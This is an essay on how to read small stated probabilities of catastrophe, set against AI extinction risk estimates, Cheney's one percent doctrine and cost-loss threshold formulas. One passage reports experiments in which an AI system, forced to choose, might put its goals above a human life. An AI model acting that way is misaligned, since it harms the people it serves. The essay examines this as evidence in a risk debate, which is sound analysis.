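# Small stated probabilities as claims that a catastrophe is serious enough to act on

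## What can a small stated probability of catastrophe mean?

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal whose research helped lay the foundations of modern artificial intelligence, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that disasters such as human extinction are so terrible that "even if there was only a 1% chance" of one, the risk would be unacceptable. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported the remark in *Fortune*, in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. The 1 percent is a level of risk Bengio considers too high to accept, rather than his estimate of the chance of extinction, though someone skimming the article could mistake it for one. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page of quotations that accompanies a book on the subject, reports that in 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly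 20 percent.

People warn of many dangers by giving a small probability, and Dick Cheney famously used the figure of 1 percent in counterterrorism when he was American vice president. Someone who gives such a number may be estimating how likely the disaster is, saying only that it could happen, or saying that it is likely enough to act on. A listener who confuses these meanings will argue about the wrong thing, for instance by disputing whether the chance is really 1 percent when the speaker meant that 1 percent would be too much.

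### Frequency, credence and expected loss

A frequency is how often an event happens in a set of comparable cases, which statisticians call a reference class. If the reference class is a city's drivers, and 30 out of every 1,000 crash in a given year, the frequency is 3 percent. An insurer can check it by counting.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, an online explainer, illustrates it with a coin that someone has flipped and slapped against a wrist. The coin has already landed heads or tails, so anyone who still says "50 percent heads" is describing their own ignorance.

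The traditional definition of a degree of belief, or credence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out, uses bets. A person's credence in an event is 0.1 if 10 pence is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The stakes should really be in units of value to the bettor, because a pound means more to a pauper than to a billionaire. The definition works poorly for catastrophes, because a winner may have no use for the winnings. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world had ended. The usual solution is to ask which price the person regards as fair, whether or not anyone places the bet.

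Expected loss is probability multiplied by harm. A 1 percent chance of losing a £300,000 house is an expected loss of £3,000. The same multiplication gives very large results when the harm is everyone's death. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) notes in passing that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent would save over eight million lives in expectation, which is one thousandth of a world population of a little over eight billion. This figure is an average over two possible outcomes, one in which everyone dies and one in which the catastrophe doesn't happen. It lets people compare an uncertain disaster with the certain cost of preventing it. The comparison yields an action threshold, the lowest probability at which a given precaution is worth its cost.

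### Why nobody can count extinctions

Human extinction has never happened, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate its probability. Nor can we check a forecast by waiting, because nobody would be left to record an extinction, and survival would not show that the forecast was wrong. A forecast of a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2100, for example, also implies a 90 percent chance of survival.

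Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that the past events people have proposed as comparisons for AI tell us little about whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. They consider the extinction of animal species, upheavals such as the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths. Among extinction risks, they make an exception only for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use a purely physical relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to extrapolate to the large ones nobody has seen.

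Even someone with more faith in the method gets a wide range of estimates. Freitas-Groff (2023) tried different ways of combining and interpreting reference classes for human extinction caused by AI by 2070, and got starting probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The highest is more than 1,600 times the lowest. By comparison, an insurer who switches from one sensible set of drivers to another might see an estimate change by a fifth.

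A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much either, at least for very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. The first always gives the exact true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so it gives a one-in-a-million event a probability ten thousand times too high. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95 percent chance of the better score under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. These figures depend on their assumptions, such as true probabilities being spread evenly between 0 and 1, but they are surely right that no real track record could reveal this kind of error.

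A figure such as "10 percent" for extinction by AI is therefore a credence, not a frequency measured across many similar worlds. It can still be worth something, since credences can rest on good reasons as well as bad ones.

### One sentence, three readings

Take the sentence "there is a 10 percent chance of disaster," and write P for the probability of the disaster.

On the estimate reading, the figure is the speaker's measure of how likely the event is: P is about 0.10. The speaker is committed to 10 as opposed to 3 or 30, and also to a 90 percent chance that the disaster doesn't come. Since nobody can check the figure by counting, critics have to go after what it rests on. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 post on his own site, shows how that could go. He asks readers for four probabilities, all on the assumption that regulation stays roughly as it is:

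- A: within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences will protect us.

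The risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]. The middle bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. If the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75 (invented values, not Bengio's), the risk is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 10 percent. Someone who trusts the defences more and sets P(D) at 0.9 gets 4 percent. On the estimate reading, these two people disagree about the risk because they disagree about P(D), so evidence about defences should change one of their estimates.

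On the possibility reading, the same sentence means only that the disaster could happen, so P is greater than 0. The speaker uses the "10" only to say that the disaster shouldn't be ruled out. One coherent story about how the disaster might unfold is enough to support this claim. To refute it, a critic would have to show that the disaster is impossible, which hardly anyone can do for a future technology.

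On the threshold reading, the speaker means that the event is likely enough to require action, whatever the exact number. If t is the action threshold, the claim is that the probability P is at least t. The claim is also about the precaution, because t depends on what the precaution costs and how much good it would do. It takes a smaller chance to justify a safety inspection than to justify closing an industry, so "likely enough to act on" is incomplete until somebody specifies the action. The speaker can be wrong by overestimating P or by underestimating t. A critic who accepts the 10 percent can therefore still reject the claim by arguing that the precaution is more expensive or less effective than advertised, and that t is above 10 percent as a result.

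A threshold claim doesn't even need a figure. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many leading researchers signed in 2023, calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and contains no probability at all. According to If Anyone Builds It, the signatories include Bengio, at about 20 percent that year, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, who was above 80. As estimates those figures are far apart. Both men could sign because both thought the risk was over the line. (They might well have parted ways over a more specific demand, since "global priority" covers a lot of ground.)

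Someone can also reject the stated probabilities and still agree that a risk of that size would justify action. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the numbers that people give for AI extinction, but they grant that a 10 percent risk over a few decades would obviously be enough to make the issue a top priority for society. They object that nobody has shown whether the risk is high enough to justify that priority.

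### From "it could happen" to "act on it"

The possibility reading is weaker than the threshold reading, though the two are easy to confuse. If a precaution has any downside, the probability needed to justify it is above zero. Any catastrophe that meets this threshold is therefore possible, but many possible catastrophes don't meet it. An alien invasion is possible in the sense that nobody can prove it won't happen, but, as Narayanan and Kapoor remark, governments don't worry about it much.

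In GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks*, a podcast host summarising a conversation with Bengio has him asking why we should not proceed with tremendous caution if there is even a small chance of an existential threat. Put like that, the question relies on an unstated premise that the harm would be great enough to justify such caution even at that small chance. The premise may well be true, but it needs its own defence, because tremendous caution could delay medicines or reduce incomes, for example, and a small chance could mean one in fifty or one in fifty billion.

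In the 2025 interview Bengio also pointed to experiments in which an AI system, forced to choose between its goals and a human life, might choose the human's death. If the experiments are sound, they show that such behaviour can occur, which directly supports the possibility reading. They should also raise a reasonable person's credence in disaster, perhaps by a lot. But deciding whether to act still requires estimating that increase and comparing the resulting credence with the level at which the proposed precaution is worth taking. The estimate depends partly on how often such a choice would arise outside a test built to force it, which the experiments don't establish.

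Bengio has been more explicit than the podcast summary. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that produces a podcast on global problems, he said that nobody, himself included, has any guarantee that the companies' current safety methods will fail. "But that's not the bar," he added, and again called a 1 percent chance of something going very badly unacceptable. He was rejecting the demand for proof of disaster and proposing a much lower standard.

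### Hypothetical and asserted figures

Someone who says "even if it were only 1 percent" is asserting a conditional, that a 1 percent chance would be too high, whereas someone who says "I put it at 10 percent" is giving a probability. Learning that the true chance is 8 percent or 0.01 percent would not refute the conditional, although at 0.01 percent it would have little bearing on our situation. The conditional gives a reason to act only when combined with a second premise, that the chance really is 1 percent or more. Speakers often leave this premise to the audience, who may supply it without noticing.

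Bengio's remark only puts his threshold at 1 percent or lower, since he might find 0.1 percent unacceptable as well. He also may not have calculated the figure. In the 2025 version he applied the same 1 percent to extinction and to what he called less radical catastrophes, such as the destruction of democracies. A threshold based on expected loss should be lower for extinction, at least where the precautions are equally burdensome. He seems to have used 1 percent to mean a probability that is very small but still too high.

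Bengio has also kept making the remark as his outlook has changed. In January 2026, Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that new research had made him more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin." Four months later he repeated the 1 percent line to 80,000 Hours. This is consistent, because a person can grow more hopeful about a danger without becoming more willing to tolerate it. The 1 percent is also hypothetical, so it need not fall when his estimate does.

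Some people state a probability of catastrophe as their own belief. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving writes that he believes there is "about a 50% chance we all die" from the development of AI smarter than people. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger's figure is a lower bound, so on its own it is consistent with an estimate of 11 percent or 60 percent.

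So a stated number does not show which reading is right. Axios reports that inside an AI lab a 10 percent figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while people outside increasingly hear a safety alarm, as they would if an aircraft maker's head of safety announced a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The first use leans toward the possibility reading and the second is close to the threshold reading, but neither group is necessarily treating the figure as a measurement.

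### Changing the number

One way to find out what a speaker means by 10 percent is to replace it with 5 or 20 percent and see what else changes. On the estimate reading, the change matters because expected loss moves in proportion, so with eight billion lives at stake it goes from 800 million to 400 million or 1.6 billion. Anything that depends on the size of the risk, such as how to divide a budget between AI and pandemics, should change too. On the threshold reading, the speaker's recommendations should stay the same as long as the new figure is still above the threshold. The footnote to the quotations at If Anyone Builds It fits this reading, since its writers hold that even 5 percent is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI. On the possibility reading, the speaker could replace 10 percent with one in a million and only the emphasis would change.

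An unchanged recommendation doesn't prove the threshold reading, though. Someone with a careful estimate of 10 percent, facing a yes-or-no decision whose threshold is 1 percent, would also give the same advice at 5 or 20 percent. To tell the two apart, it helps to look at whether the speaker revises the number when evidence comes in, or corrects a journalist who doubles it.

Another way to test what a speaker means by "10 percent" is to suppose that the price of the precaution rises a hundredfold while nothing about the disaster changes. The speaker should still say 10 percent if it was an estimate, but may have to withdraw the claim if it meant "likely enough to act on."

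## What was the one percent doctrine, and how was it applied?

In November 2001, two months after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, Dick Cheney heard that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. His reaction became known as the one percent doctrine, a phrase that the journalist Suskind (2006) used as the title of his book on American counterterrorism. Suskind reports Cheney as saying that if there was even a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get the bomb, the government had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response." On this account, Cheney wanted the government to act as hard as if the danger were certain. This goes beyond the threshold reading of a small number, which leaves open how hard to act.

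### The campfire meeting

George Tenet's 2007 memoir of running the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), *At the Center of the Storm*, describes what led up to the remark. Retired Pakistani scientists, engineers and military officers had founded Ummah Tameer-e-Nau (UTN), a charity whose stated purpose was relief work in Afghanistan. Its chairman, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, was a former director for nuclear power at Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission and had published a book predicting that the world would soon end in a nuclear holocaust. The head of Libyan intelligence told a CIA officer that UTN had tried to sell Libya a nuclear weapon. A Western intelligence service then passed on a source's report of a campfire meeting in Afghanistan in August 2001. According to the source, Mahmood and a colleague, the engineer Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, had discussed with bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri,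 how al-Qaeda might build a bomb.

According to Albright and Higgins's *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists* (2002), Pakistan detained both men for questioning on 23 October at American request. Tenet complains that the Pakistani interrogators treated UTN's officials with deference and let them go home after each day's questioning. In late November he went to the White House to get the president's help. He took Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's work on weapons of mass destruction, and an analyst he calls Kevin K.

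### Two versions of the remark

According to Tenet, Cheney asked whether al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon. An analyst replied that by a traditional assessment "they probably do not," but he couldn't assure the vice president of that. Cheney then said that if there was a one percent chance they did, "you have to pursue it as if it were true."

In Suskind's account, Cheney describes a "low-probability, high-impact event" that called for a new way of thinking, then says the sentence about certainty. In the passage Suskind read aloud on PBS NewsHour, Cheney adds that "it's not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence," only about the response. Critics of the doctrine attack that line most, and Tenet's version has nothing like it. Suskind was not in the room, and in Democracy Now!'s *The One Percent Doctrine*, a broadcast interview, he said he had more than a hundred sources but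 declined to discuss them further. Tenet was in the room, but he was writing after the quotation had become notorious, and he had his own part in these events to defend. It seems safe to say that Cheney named 1 percent, but the rest of the famous wording depends on Suskind's reporting.

The difference in wording matters because to "pursue" a lead as if it were true could just mean investigating it thoroughly, while treating it as a certainty "in terms of our response" could cover anything up to a war. The 1 percent also refers to different events: for Suskind, the chance that scientists are helping al-Qaeda, and for Tenet, the chance that al-Qaeda already has a weapon. (On Democracy Now! Suskind retold it as the chance that someone had given terrorists weapons of mass destruction.) After the campfire report, the chance that the scientists were giving some help was surely far above 1 percent,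 whereas a finished bomb was much less likely.

Cheney supplied the 1 percent figure himself, as a probability at which he would want action. Nobody in either account estimates the probability at 1 percent. The analyst's "probably do not" could mean 1 percent or 30 percent, and his refusal to give an assurance meant only that a bomb was possible.

President George W. Bush sent Tenet to Pakistan the next day. President Pervez Musharraf objected that these were men hiding in caves, but agreed to a tougher investigation. After American experts arrived with polygraphs, Mahmood confirmed the meeting and admitted giving al-Qaeda's leaders a rough, hand-drawn bomb design. He said he had told bin Laden that the hardest part was getting the fissile material, and that bin Laden had asked, "What if we already have the material?" Mahmood couldn't tell whether the question was hypothetical. Tenet concludes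 that the investigation apparently disrupted UTN at an early stage.

The WMD Commission, a presidential commission, later compared what American agencies had believed about al-Qaeda's weapons with what was found in Afghanistan. Its *Case Study* says the agencies had correctly judged that al-Qaeda had only a limited ability to cause mass casualties with such weapons, although the war revealed important new information about the group's research. The traditional assessment was therefore about right, but there was also something worth investigating. The United Nations put UTN on its sanctions list on 24 December 2001, and the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends Four Entries* (2026) shows that it was still listed in August 2026, when the committee updated its entry.

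### A threshold and a response

Suskind's sentence contains a threshold, a probability of at least 1 percent, and a rule for any threat that meets it, which is to respond as if the threat were certain. Someone can accept the threshold and reject the rule. For example, Yoshua Bengio's remark that a 1 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable contains a threshold, but it doesn't imply that people should act as though extinction were certain.

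A doctor who sees a shadow on an X-ray and thinks there is a 1 percent chance of cancer may well order a scan but wouldn't start chemotherapy. The threshold means that some precaution is justified at 1 percent, whereas Cheney's rule requires every precaution that would be justified at 100 percent. Since the expected loss at 1 percent is a hundredth of the loss at certainty, many precautions that are justified at certainty aren't justified at 1 percent.

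Sometimes the two coincide. Flying the CIA director to Islamabad is a trivial burden compared with even a 1 percent chance of a nuclear explosion in a city, so the government should do it whether the chance is 1 percent or 100 percent. A war is different. In the White House transcript *Interview of the Vice President by Tim Russert* (2006), Cheney said that a nuclear weapon on September 11 would have caused casualties to rival the deaths in all of America's wars. That is more than a million people, so a 1 percent chance of such an attack amounts to something over 10,000 expected deaths. In the London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2008), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron put the Iraqi deaths that followed the American invasion at tens or hundreds of thousands. If we count all lives equally, a war like that could be worth fighting to stop a certain attack on Cheney's scale but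 not to remove a 1 percent chance of one, even if the war is sure to work.

Waldron extends the same point to torture. Many people who oppose torture make an exception for the "ticking bomb" case, where a prisoner knows the location of a nuclear device and will reveal it only under torture. In reality, nobody would know that the device existed, that this prisoner could find it, or that the information would come in time. Under Cheney's rule these doubts don't matter, because if certainty would justify torture, so does a 1 percent chance. Torture, which even its defenders reserve for an imaginary extreme, could then be used on ordinary suspicion.

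The rule also doesn't help officials choose between competing threats. Tenet recalls rumours that a small nuclear device was on its way to New York, and the Department of Energy quietly sent radiation detectors there. Officials couldn't rule out Washington as the target either. If they treated both threats as certain, they would have no reason to put more detectors in New York than in Washington, even if the New York threat were ten times as credible.

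### A hundred leads

Suppose the CIA gets 100 independent leads, each with a 1 percent chance of being real. A government that treats every lead as a certainty mounts 100 full responses, and on average 99 of them are to false leads. The chance that all 100 leads are false is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. The chance that exactly one is real is also about 37 percent, and the chance that two or more are real is about 26 percent.

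Whether this is a foolish way to behave depends on how burdensome the response is. Nuclear smuggling is a real case with similar odds. According to *One man's quest to keep nukes away from Al Qaeda*, a 2009 profile of Mowatt-Larssen in The Christian Science Monitor, the International Atomic Energy Agency had identified more than 1,300 cases of nuclear smuggling since 1993, of which 18, or about 1.4 percent, involved material that could go into a bomb. Those 18 cases together involved less than 11 pounds of weapons-grade uranium and 1 pound of plutonium, while a bomb takes up to about 40 pounds of uranium or 20 pounds of plutonium. Hardly anyone would say that the police should have ignored the 1,300 cases, because investigating a smuggler takes little effort and the rare case that involves bomb material is very dangerous.

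Tim Russert, interviewing Cheney in 2006, put the cost of the Iraq invasion so far at $300 billion. A hundred invasions at that cost would total $30 trillion, more than twice what the American economy produced that year, and would deal with one real threat on average. Responses such as the large deployments of soldiers to Grand Central Station at various times in 2003 fall between these extremes. Waldron, drawing on Suskind's book, traces those alerts to a theory, apparently unfounded, that al-Qaeda was hiding target coordinates inside digital images.

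The leads may not be independent, either. A captured al-Qaeda trainer, Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, told the Egyptians that al-Qaeda had worked with Russian gangsters to bring canisters of nuclear material into New York, but he later retracted the claim. According to an interviewer for The American Prospect, Suskind's book reports that the United States had sent al-Libi to Egypt to be tortured. If 100 leads all come from one such informant, and there is a 1 percent chance that he is telling the truth, the expected number of real leads is still one, but there is a 99 percent chance that none are real and a 1 percent chance that they all are. An agency that counted them as 100 separate warnings would think it had much more evidence than it did. A low threshold makes this worse, because even a poor source can make a threat seem 1 percent likely.

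### Did the doctrine lead to Iraq?

Suskind told Democracy Now! that the remark separated analysis from action and let suspicion alone justify the use of American power, and that it then shaped policy in Afghanistan, Iraq and the wider war on terror. By this reasoning, Judis (2006) writes in *Panic Attack*, the United States had to make sure that Saddam Hussein never developed a nuclear weapon and handed it to terrorists, even if there was only a 1 percent chance that he would. Judis points out that this is a case for preventive war, and that a succession of wars could result if India and Pakistan reasoned about each other in the same way.

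In making the public case for invading Iraq, though, Bush and Cheney claimed a high probability of a threat, not a low one that was serious enough to act on. In clips that Michigan Public (2007) carried with an interview of Tenet, Bush speaks of "clear evidence of peril" and Cheney says he believes Saddam has "reconstituted nuclear weapons." Tenet says in the same interview that the CIA believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme but didn't expect it to have a weapon until 2007 or 2009. Leaders who thought a 1 percent chance was enough had no need to claim more than their intelligence supported, unless they doubted that the public would accept so low a threshold. Bush also said that the country couldn't wait for "final proof," which is closer to the doctrine, but many people who want good evidence would agree that proof is too much to ask.

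Suskind himself also reported other motives for the Iraq war. He told Democracy Now! that overthrowing Saddam was on the agenda at the administration's first National Security Council meeting in January 2001, ten months before Cheney's remark. He described the war as an attempt to make an example of Saddam so that other countries would think twice about challenging the United States. If that is right, the plan can't have come from the doctrine, though the doctrine made it easier to justify.

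Better evidence for Suskind's account comes from Cheney's 2006 interview with Russert, who asked whether Cheney would still have invaded if the CIA had told him beforehand that Saddam's chemical and biological weapons had been degraded and that Saddam had no nuclear programme. Cheney stood by the invasion, saying that Saddam had the capability and would have gone back to making weapons once sanctions ended. Russert had in effect lowered the probability, and Cheney's recommendation stayed the same. That is consistent with a very low threshold for action, but equally consistent with a decision that never depended on the probability.

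### The threats that got a smaller response

The administration did not treat every 1 percent threat as a certainty. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine*, a blog post about Suskind's book, calls this obvious. It argues that because nearly anything has a 1 percent chance of happening, a government with that threshold can act whenever it likes and use the doctrine as an excuse to ignore analysis it doesn't want to hear.

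One example comes from November 2001, the same month as the briefing. Suskind told Democracy Now! that at the end of the month the CIA warned Bush that bin Laden would escape from the Tora Bora caves unless American troops moved in, because the Afghan allies there were exhausted and not really committed. Bush did not send the troops, apparently deferring to his defence secretary and his commanding general. The chance that bin Laden, who had been asking about bombs at the campfire, would get away was plainly more than 1 percent.

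North Korea is another example. Russert pointed out that it had one or two potential bombs when the administration took office and two or three times as many by 2006. Cheney replied that Iran and North Korea were problems too, but that they hadn't ignored 12 years of sanctions and United Nations resolutions. That is a reason to single out Iraq, but it has little to do with probability. He also said that Iraq was probably the most likely place for terrorists, a state sponsor and weapons of mass destruction to come together. Here he was comparing probabilities, which a strict 1 percent rule would make unnecessary.

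Tenet is convinced that Cheney meant the remark to apply only to weapons of mass destruction in terrorists' hands, and never meant anyone to ignore contrary evidence. If he is right, the administration's modest response to a plot with ordinary explosives was consistent with the doctrine, though Tora Bora is harder to explain. By his account, officials first picked out a class of threats as uniquely serious, and "one percent" expressed how seriously they took it rather than a cutoff they applied to each threat. They couldn't have applied such a cutoff anyway, since "probably not, but I can't assure you" could mean a chance of 0.5 percent or 5 percent.

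*The Value of an Analytic Imagination* (2012), a critique from the Soufan Center, a security research group, goes further. It calls a 1 percent figure based on conjecture essentially meaningless, because the true probability could be anything from zero to certainty. That seems too strong, as a rough guess can still be better than nothing. Its other complaint, that a response can end up driving the analysis, is more convincing. Once a government has spent billions on a fence, analysts feel pressure to find that the country needs one. The critique's example is ballistic missile defence, which went ahead even though by 2011 it had cost $35 billion and failed 7 of 15 tightly controlled tests.

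### The case for Cheney

Cheney was reacting to a real failure. Tenet writes that before September 2001, the consensus inside and outside the government was that "guys in caves can't get WMD," and even the people he put in charge of the question expected to prove that there was nothing to find. Agencies that wait for a preponderance of evidence will drop almost every lead on such plots, including the one that matters, because a competent plot leaves little evidence until late. Telling skeptical officials to act as though the threat were real is crude, but it may overcome their disbelief better than asking them to raise their estimate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent.

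The stakes were also lopsided. Ignoring the lead if it was true might mean the destruction of a city, while following it if it was false would lose the government some money and annoy an ally. Mowatt-Larssen told The Christian Science Monitor that partial success is good enough for most things, but that keeping nuclear material from terrorists needs "a 100 percent success rate." Suskind grants that many people will ask what choice Cheney had two months after the attacks, when everyone expected another.

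As a rule about how hard to investigate, "pursue it as if it were true" is good advice. It worked in the case that prompted it, where American officials pursued the UTN lead energetically and got confessions that earlier, more deferential questioning had not produced. Unlike other responses, investigation also changes the probability. A lead that starts at 1 percent will usually fall to almost nothing after a few weeks of work, and occasionally it will jump to 50 percent. The government can then stop or do more.

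This defence fits Tenet's wording much better than Suskind's, and it depends on somebody being willing to stop. Tenet offers little reassurance about that. He writes that the government had to "rule out any possibility" of terrorists getting such weapons, which nobody can do, and he admits that he doesn't know how many other groups like UTN exist. Suskind's most telling criticism is that, whatever excuse the panic of 2001 provided, there was no fundamental correction in the next five years.

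### Buying insurance against the climate

In 2006 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein noticed that Cheney's reasoning resembled the precautionary principle, which environmentalists use to argue for strong action against unlikely but terrible outcomes. The newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman took up the comparison in a column that ran in the Cayman Compass as *Going Cheney on climate* (2009). A hacker had just released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, some of which seemed to show them massaging data. Friedman thought the evidence for warming was strong anyway, but the 1 percent argument let him address readers who now doubted it. He argued that carbon dioxide stays in the air for many years, so its effects are in practice irreversible, and that they could be catastrophic. When a problem like that has "even a 1 percent probability" of occurring, he wrote, "I buy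 insurance."

Friedman called this doing "the Cheney thing," but insurance is a much milder response than Cheney's. A homeowner who insures against fire pays a premium that reflects how unlikely a fire is, whereas one who treated the fire as certain would move out. Friedman kept the low threshold but did not treat the catastrophe as certain, which makes his version easier to defend. His 1 percent figure is also hypothetical, since he thought the real odds of catastrophic warming were a lot higher if nothing changed.

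He also asked what would happen if the danger turned out to be a hoax, a question that Cheney's remark leaves out. He thought Americans would pay more for energy for a while but end up with cleaner air, a better trade balance and less dependence on oil dictators. If he was right, those benefits would make up for most of the expense, and even a small chance of disaster would justify the precaution. The argument therefore depends much more on the benefits than on the 1 percent figure.

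Critics accused both Cheney and Friedman of being selective about which dangers called for precaution. People on each side accepted a 1 percent chance as reason enough for precautions they already wanted, but asked for better evidence before accepting anyone else's. Knowledge Problem's *Somin and Lambert on the Responsible Use of the Precautionary Principle* quotes the law professor Ilya Somin, who complained that people apply precaution to whatever they want to prevent and largely ignore the dangers their own policies create (Sunstein makes a similar objection). Somin gave Cheney on terrorism as an example. A writer at National Review replied to Friedman that the same logic could be used against the climate policies he favoured. Friedman had noted that many defenders of Cheney's doctrine on nuclear terrorism told people not to worry about the climate at all.

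## How small a probability is enough to justify action?

Someone may be right to act on a 1 percent chance of one disaster and ignore a 1 percent chance of another, though they may also be a hypocrite. The minimum probability that justifies action depends on both the precaution and the harm it is meant to prevent, and can be calculated with a short formula.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L. Doing nothing carries an expected loss of pL. A precaution costs C whether or not the catastrophe comes, and removes a fraction r of the loss. Anyone who takes it pays C for certain and still faces an expected loss of (1 − r)pL. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

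C + (1 − r)pL < pL,

which simplifies to

p > C/(rL).

C and L have to be in the same units, which is easy for flood damage and hard for human extinction. The formula also assumes that losing ten times as much is ten times as bad. People who would be ruined by a loss have reason to act at a lower probability, which is why buying fire insurance can be sensible even though the insurer expects to profit.

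In the simplest version, which meteorologists call the cost-loss model, the precaution prevents the whole loss. A fruit grower who can save a £20,000 crop from frost by running heaters for £1,000 should light them whenever the chance of frost is above 5 percent. A neighbour with the same heaters and a £4,000 crop should light them only when it is above 25 percent. A forecaster who gives the probability lets each grower apply their own cutoff, but one who announces only "frost" or "no frost" has to pick a single cutoff for both.

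In 1975, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a similar rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who might have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the 1975 formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If B is 19 times H, the doctor should treat at any probability above 5 percent. This formula is equivalent to C/(rL), because the harm to a healthy patient is the cost of the precaution (H = C) and the net benefit to a sick one is the loss prevented minus that cost (B = rL − C).

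Djulbegovic and colleagues also weight the harms of treatment by how much the patient minds them. Blood thinners prevent clots but cause bleeding, and a patient who minds a bleed twice as much as a clot has a threshold twice as high as one who minds them equally. Two patients can therefore agree on every probability and rightly make different choices. The formula isn't widely used, partly because the thresholds it gives often seem implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

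Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of ordering a test, which produces two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, because the test isn't worth the risks. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat. The sensible part of Dick Cheney's one percent doctrine is that officials should investigate a frightening lead even if it is probably false, which corresponds to testing in this middle range.

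### The same 1 percent with different precautions

Suppose a town has a 1 percent chance this year of a flood that would do £50 million of damage, and its council is considering three proposals.

| Precaution | Cost (C) | Share of loss removed (r) | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire pumps | £100,000 | 50% | 0.4% |
| Move people and property out for the year | £20 million | 80% | 50% |
| Put a temporary barrier round the town | £60 million | 100% | 120% |

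The council should hire the pumps but not evacuate anyone. It shouldn't build the barrier even if the flood is certain, because the barrier costs more than the flood damage.

The answer depends on r as much as on p, although people argue about r much less. If the pumps would prevent only a tenth of the damage, their threshold rises to 2 percent, and a 1 percent chance no longer justifies them. Precautions also reduce each other's value. Once the pumps have halved the expected damage, moving out can prevent only half as much, so its threshold doubles to 100 percent.

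The threshold is much lower in an example from *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025). A taxi driver offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two of the passenger's family. If the four of them value the five minutes at $100 in total and their lives at $10 million each, waiting is justified when the chance of being killed is above $100 divided by $40 million, or 1 in 400,000. The 1 percent chance that was far too low to justify moving the town is 4,000 times the threshold for waiting at the bridge.

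### When the exact number matters

If one expert tells the council that the chance of a flood is 1 percent and another says 10 percent, the council can ignore the disagreement, because both figures are high enough to justify pumps and too low to justify moving out. A study to find out who was right would waste money. When a decision is yes-or-no and the probability is well clear of the threshold, people only need to know whether the event is likely enough to act on.

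That changes when the council can choose the size of its response. Suppose it can hire any number of pumps, and each extra pump prevents less damage than the one before. Each pump then has its own threshold, higher than the last, and the council should keep hiring until it reaches a pump whose threshold is above the chance of a flood. A town facing a 10 percent chance should hire more pumps than a town facing 1 percent. If the council is told only that the danger is "over the line", it can justify the first pump but can't work out how many to hire.

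The size of the probability also matters when a budget can't cover every risk worth acting on. Suppose a health ministry can afford only one £1 million vaccination campaign. Either of two diseases would do £1 billion of harm in an outbreak, and a campaign would prevent half of it, so the threshold for each is 0.2 percent. If the chances of an outbreak are 1 percent and 4 percent, both are well above the threshold. But the campaign would save £5 million in expectation against the first disease and £20 million against the second, so the ministry needs to know both probabilities to choose well.

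### How much risk would justify giving up AI?

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked what chance of extinction was worth accepting for much faster economic growth. In his main model, AI raises consumption growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but has a one-off chance of killing everyone when people start using it. The only precaution is not to use AI, which removes the whole risk. C is then the extra welfare people give up by staying with slow growth, L is all the welfare of the world with AI, and the threshold is C/L.

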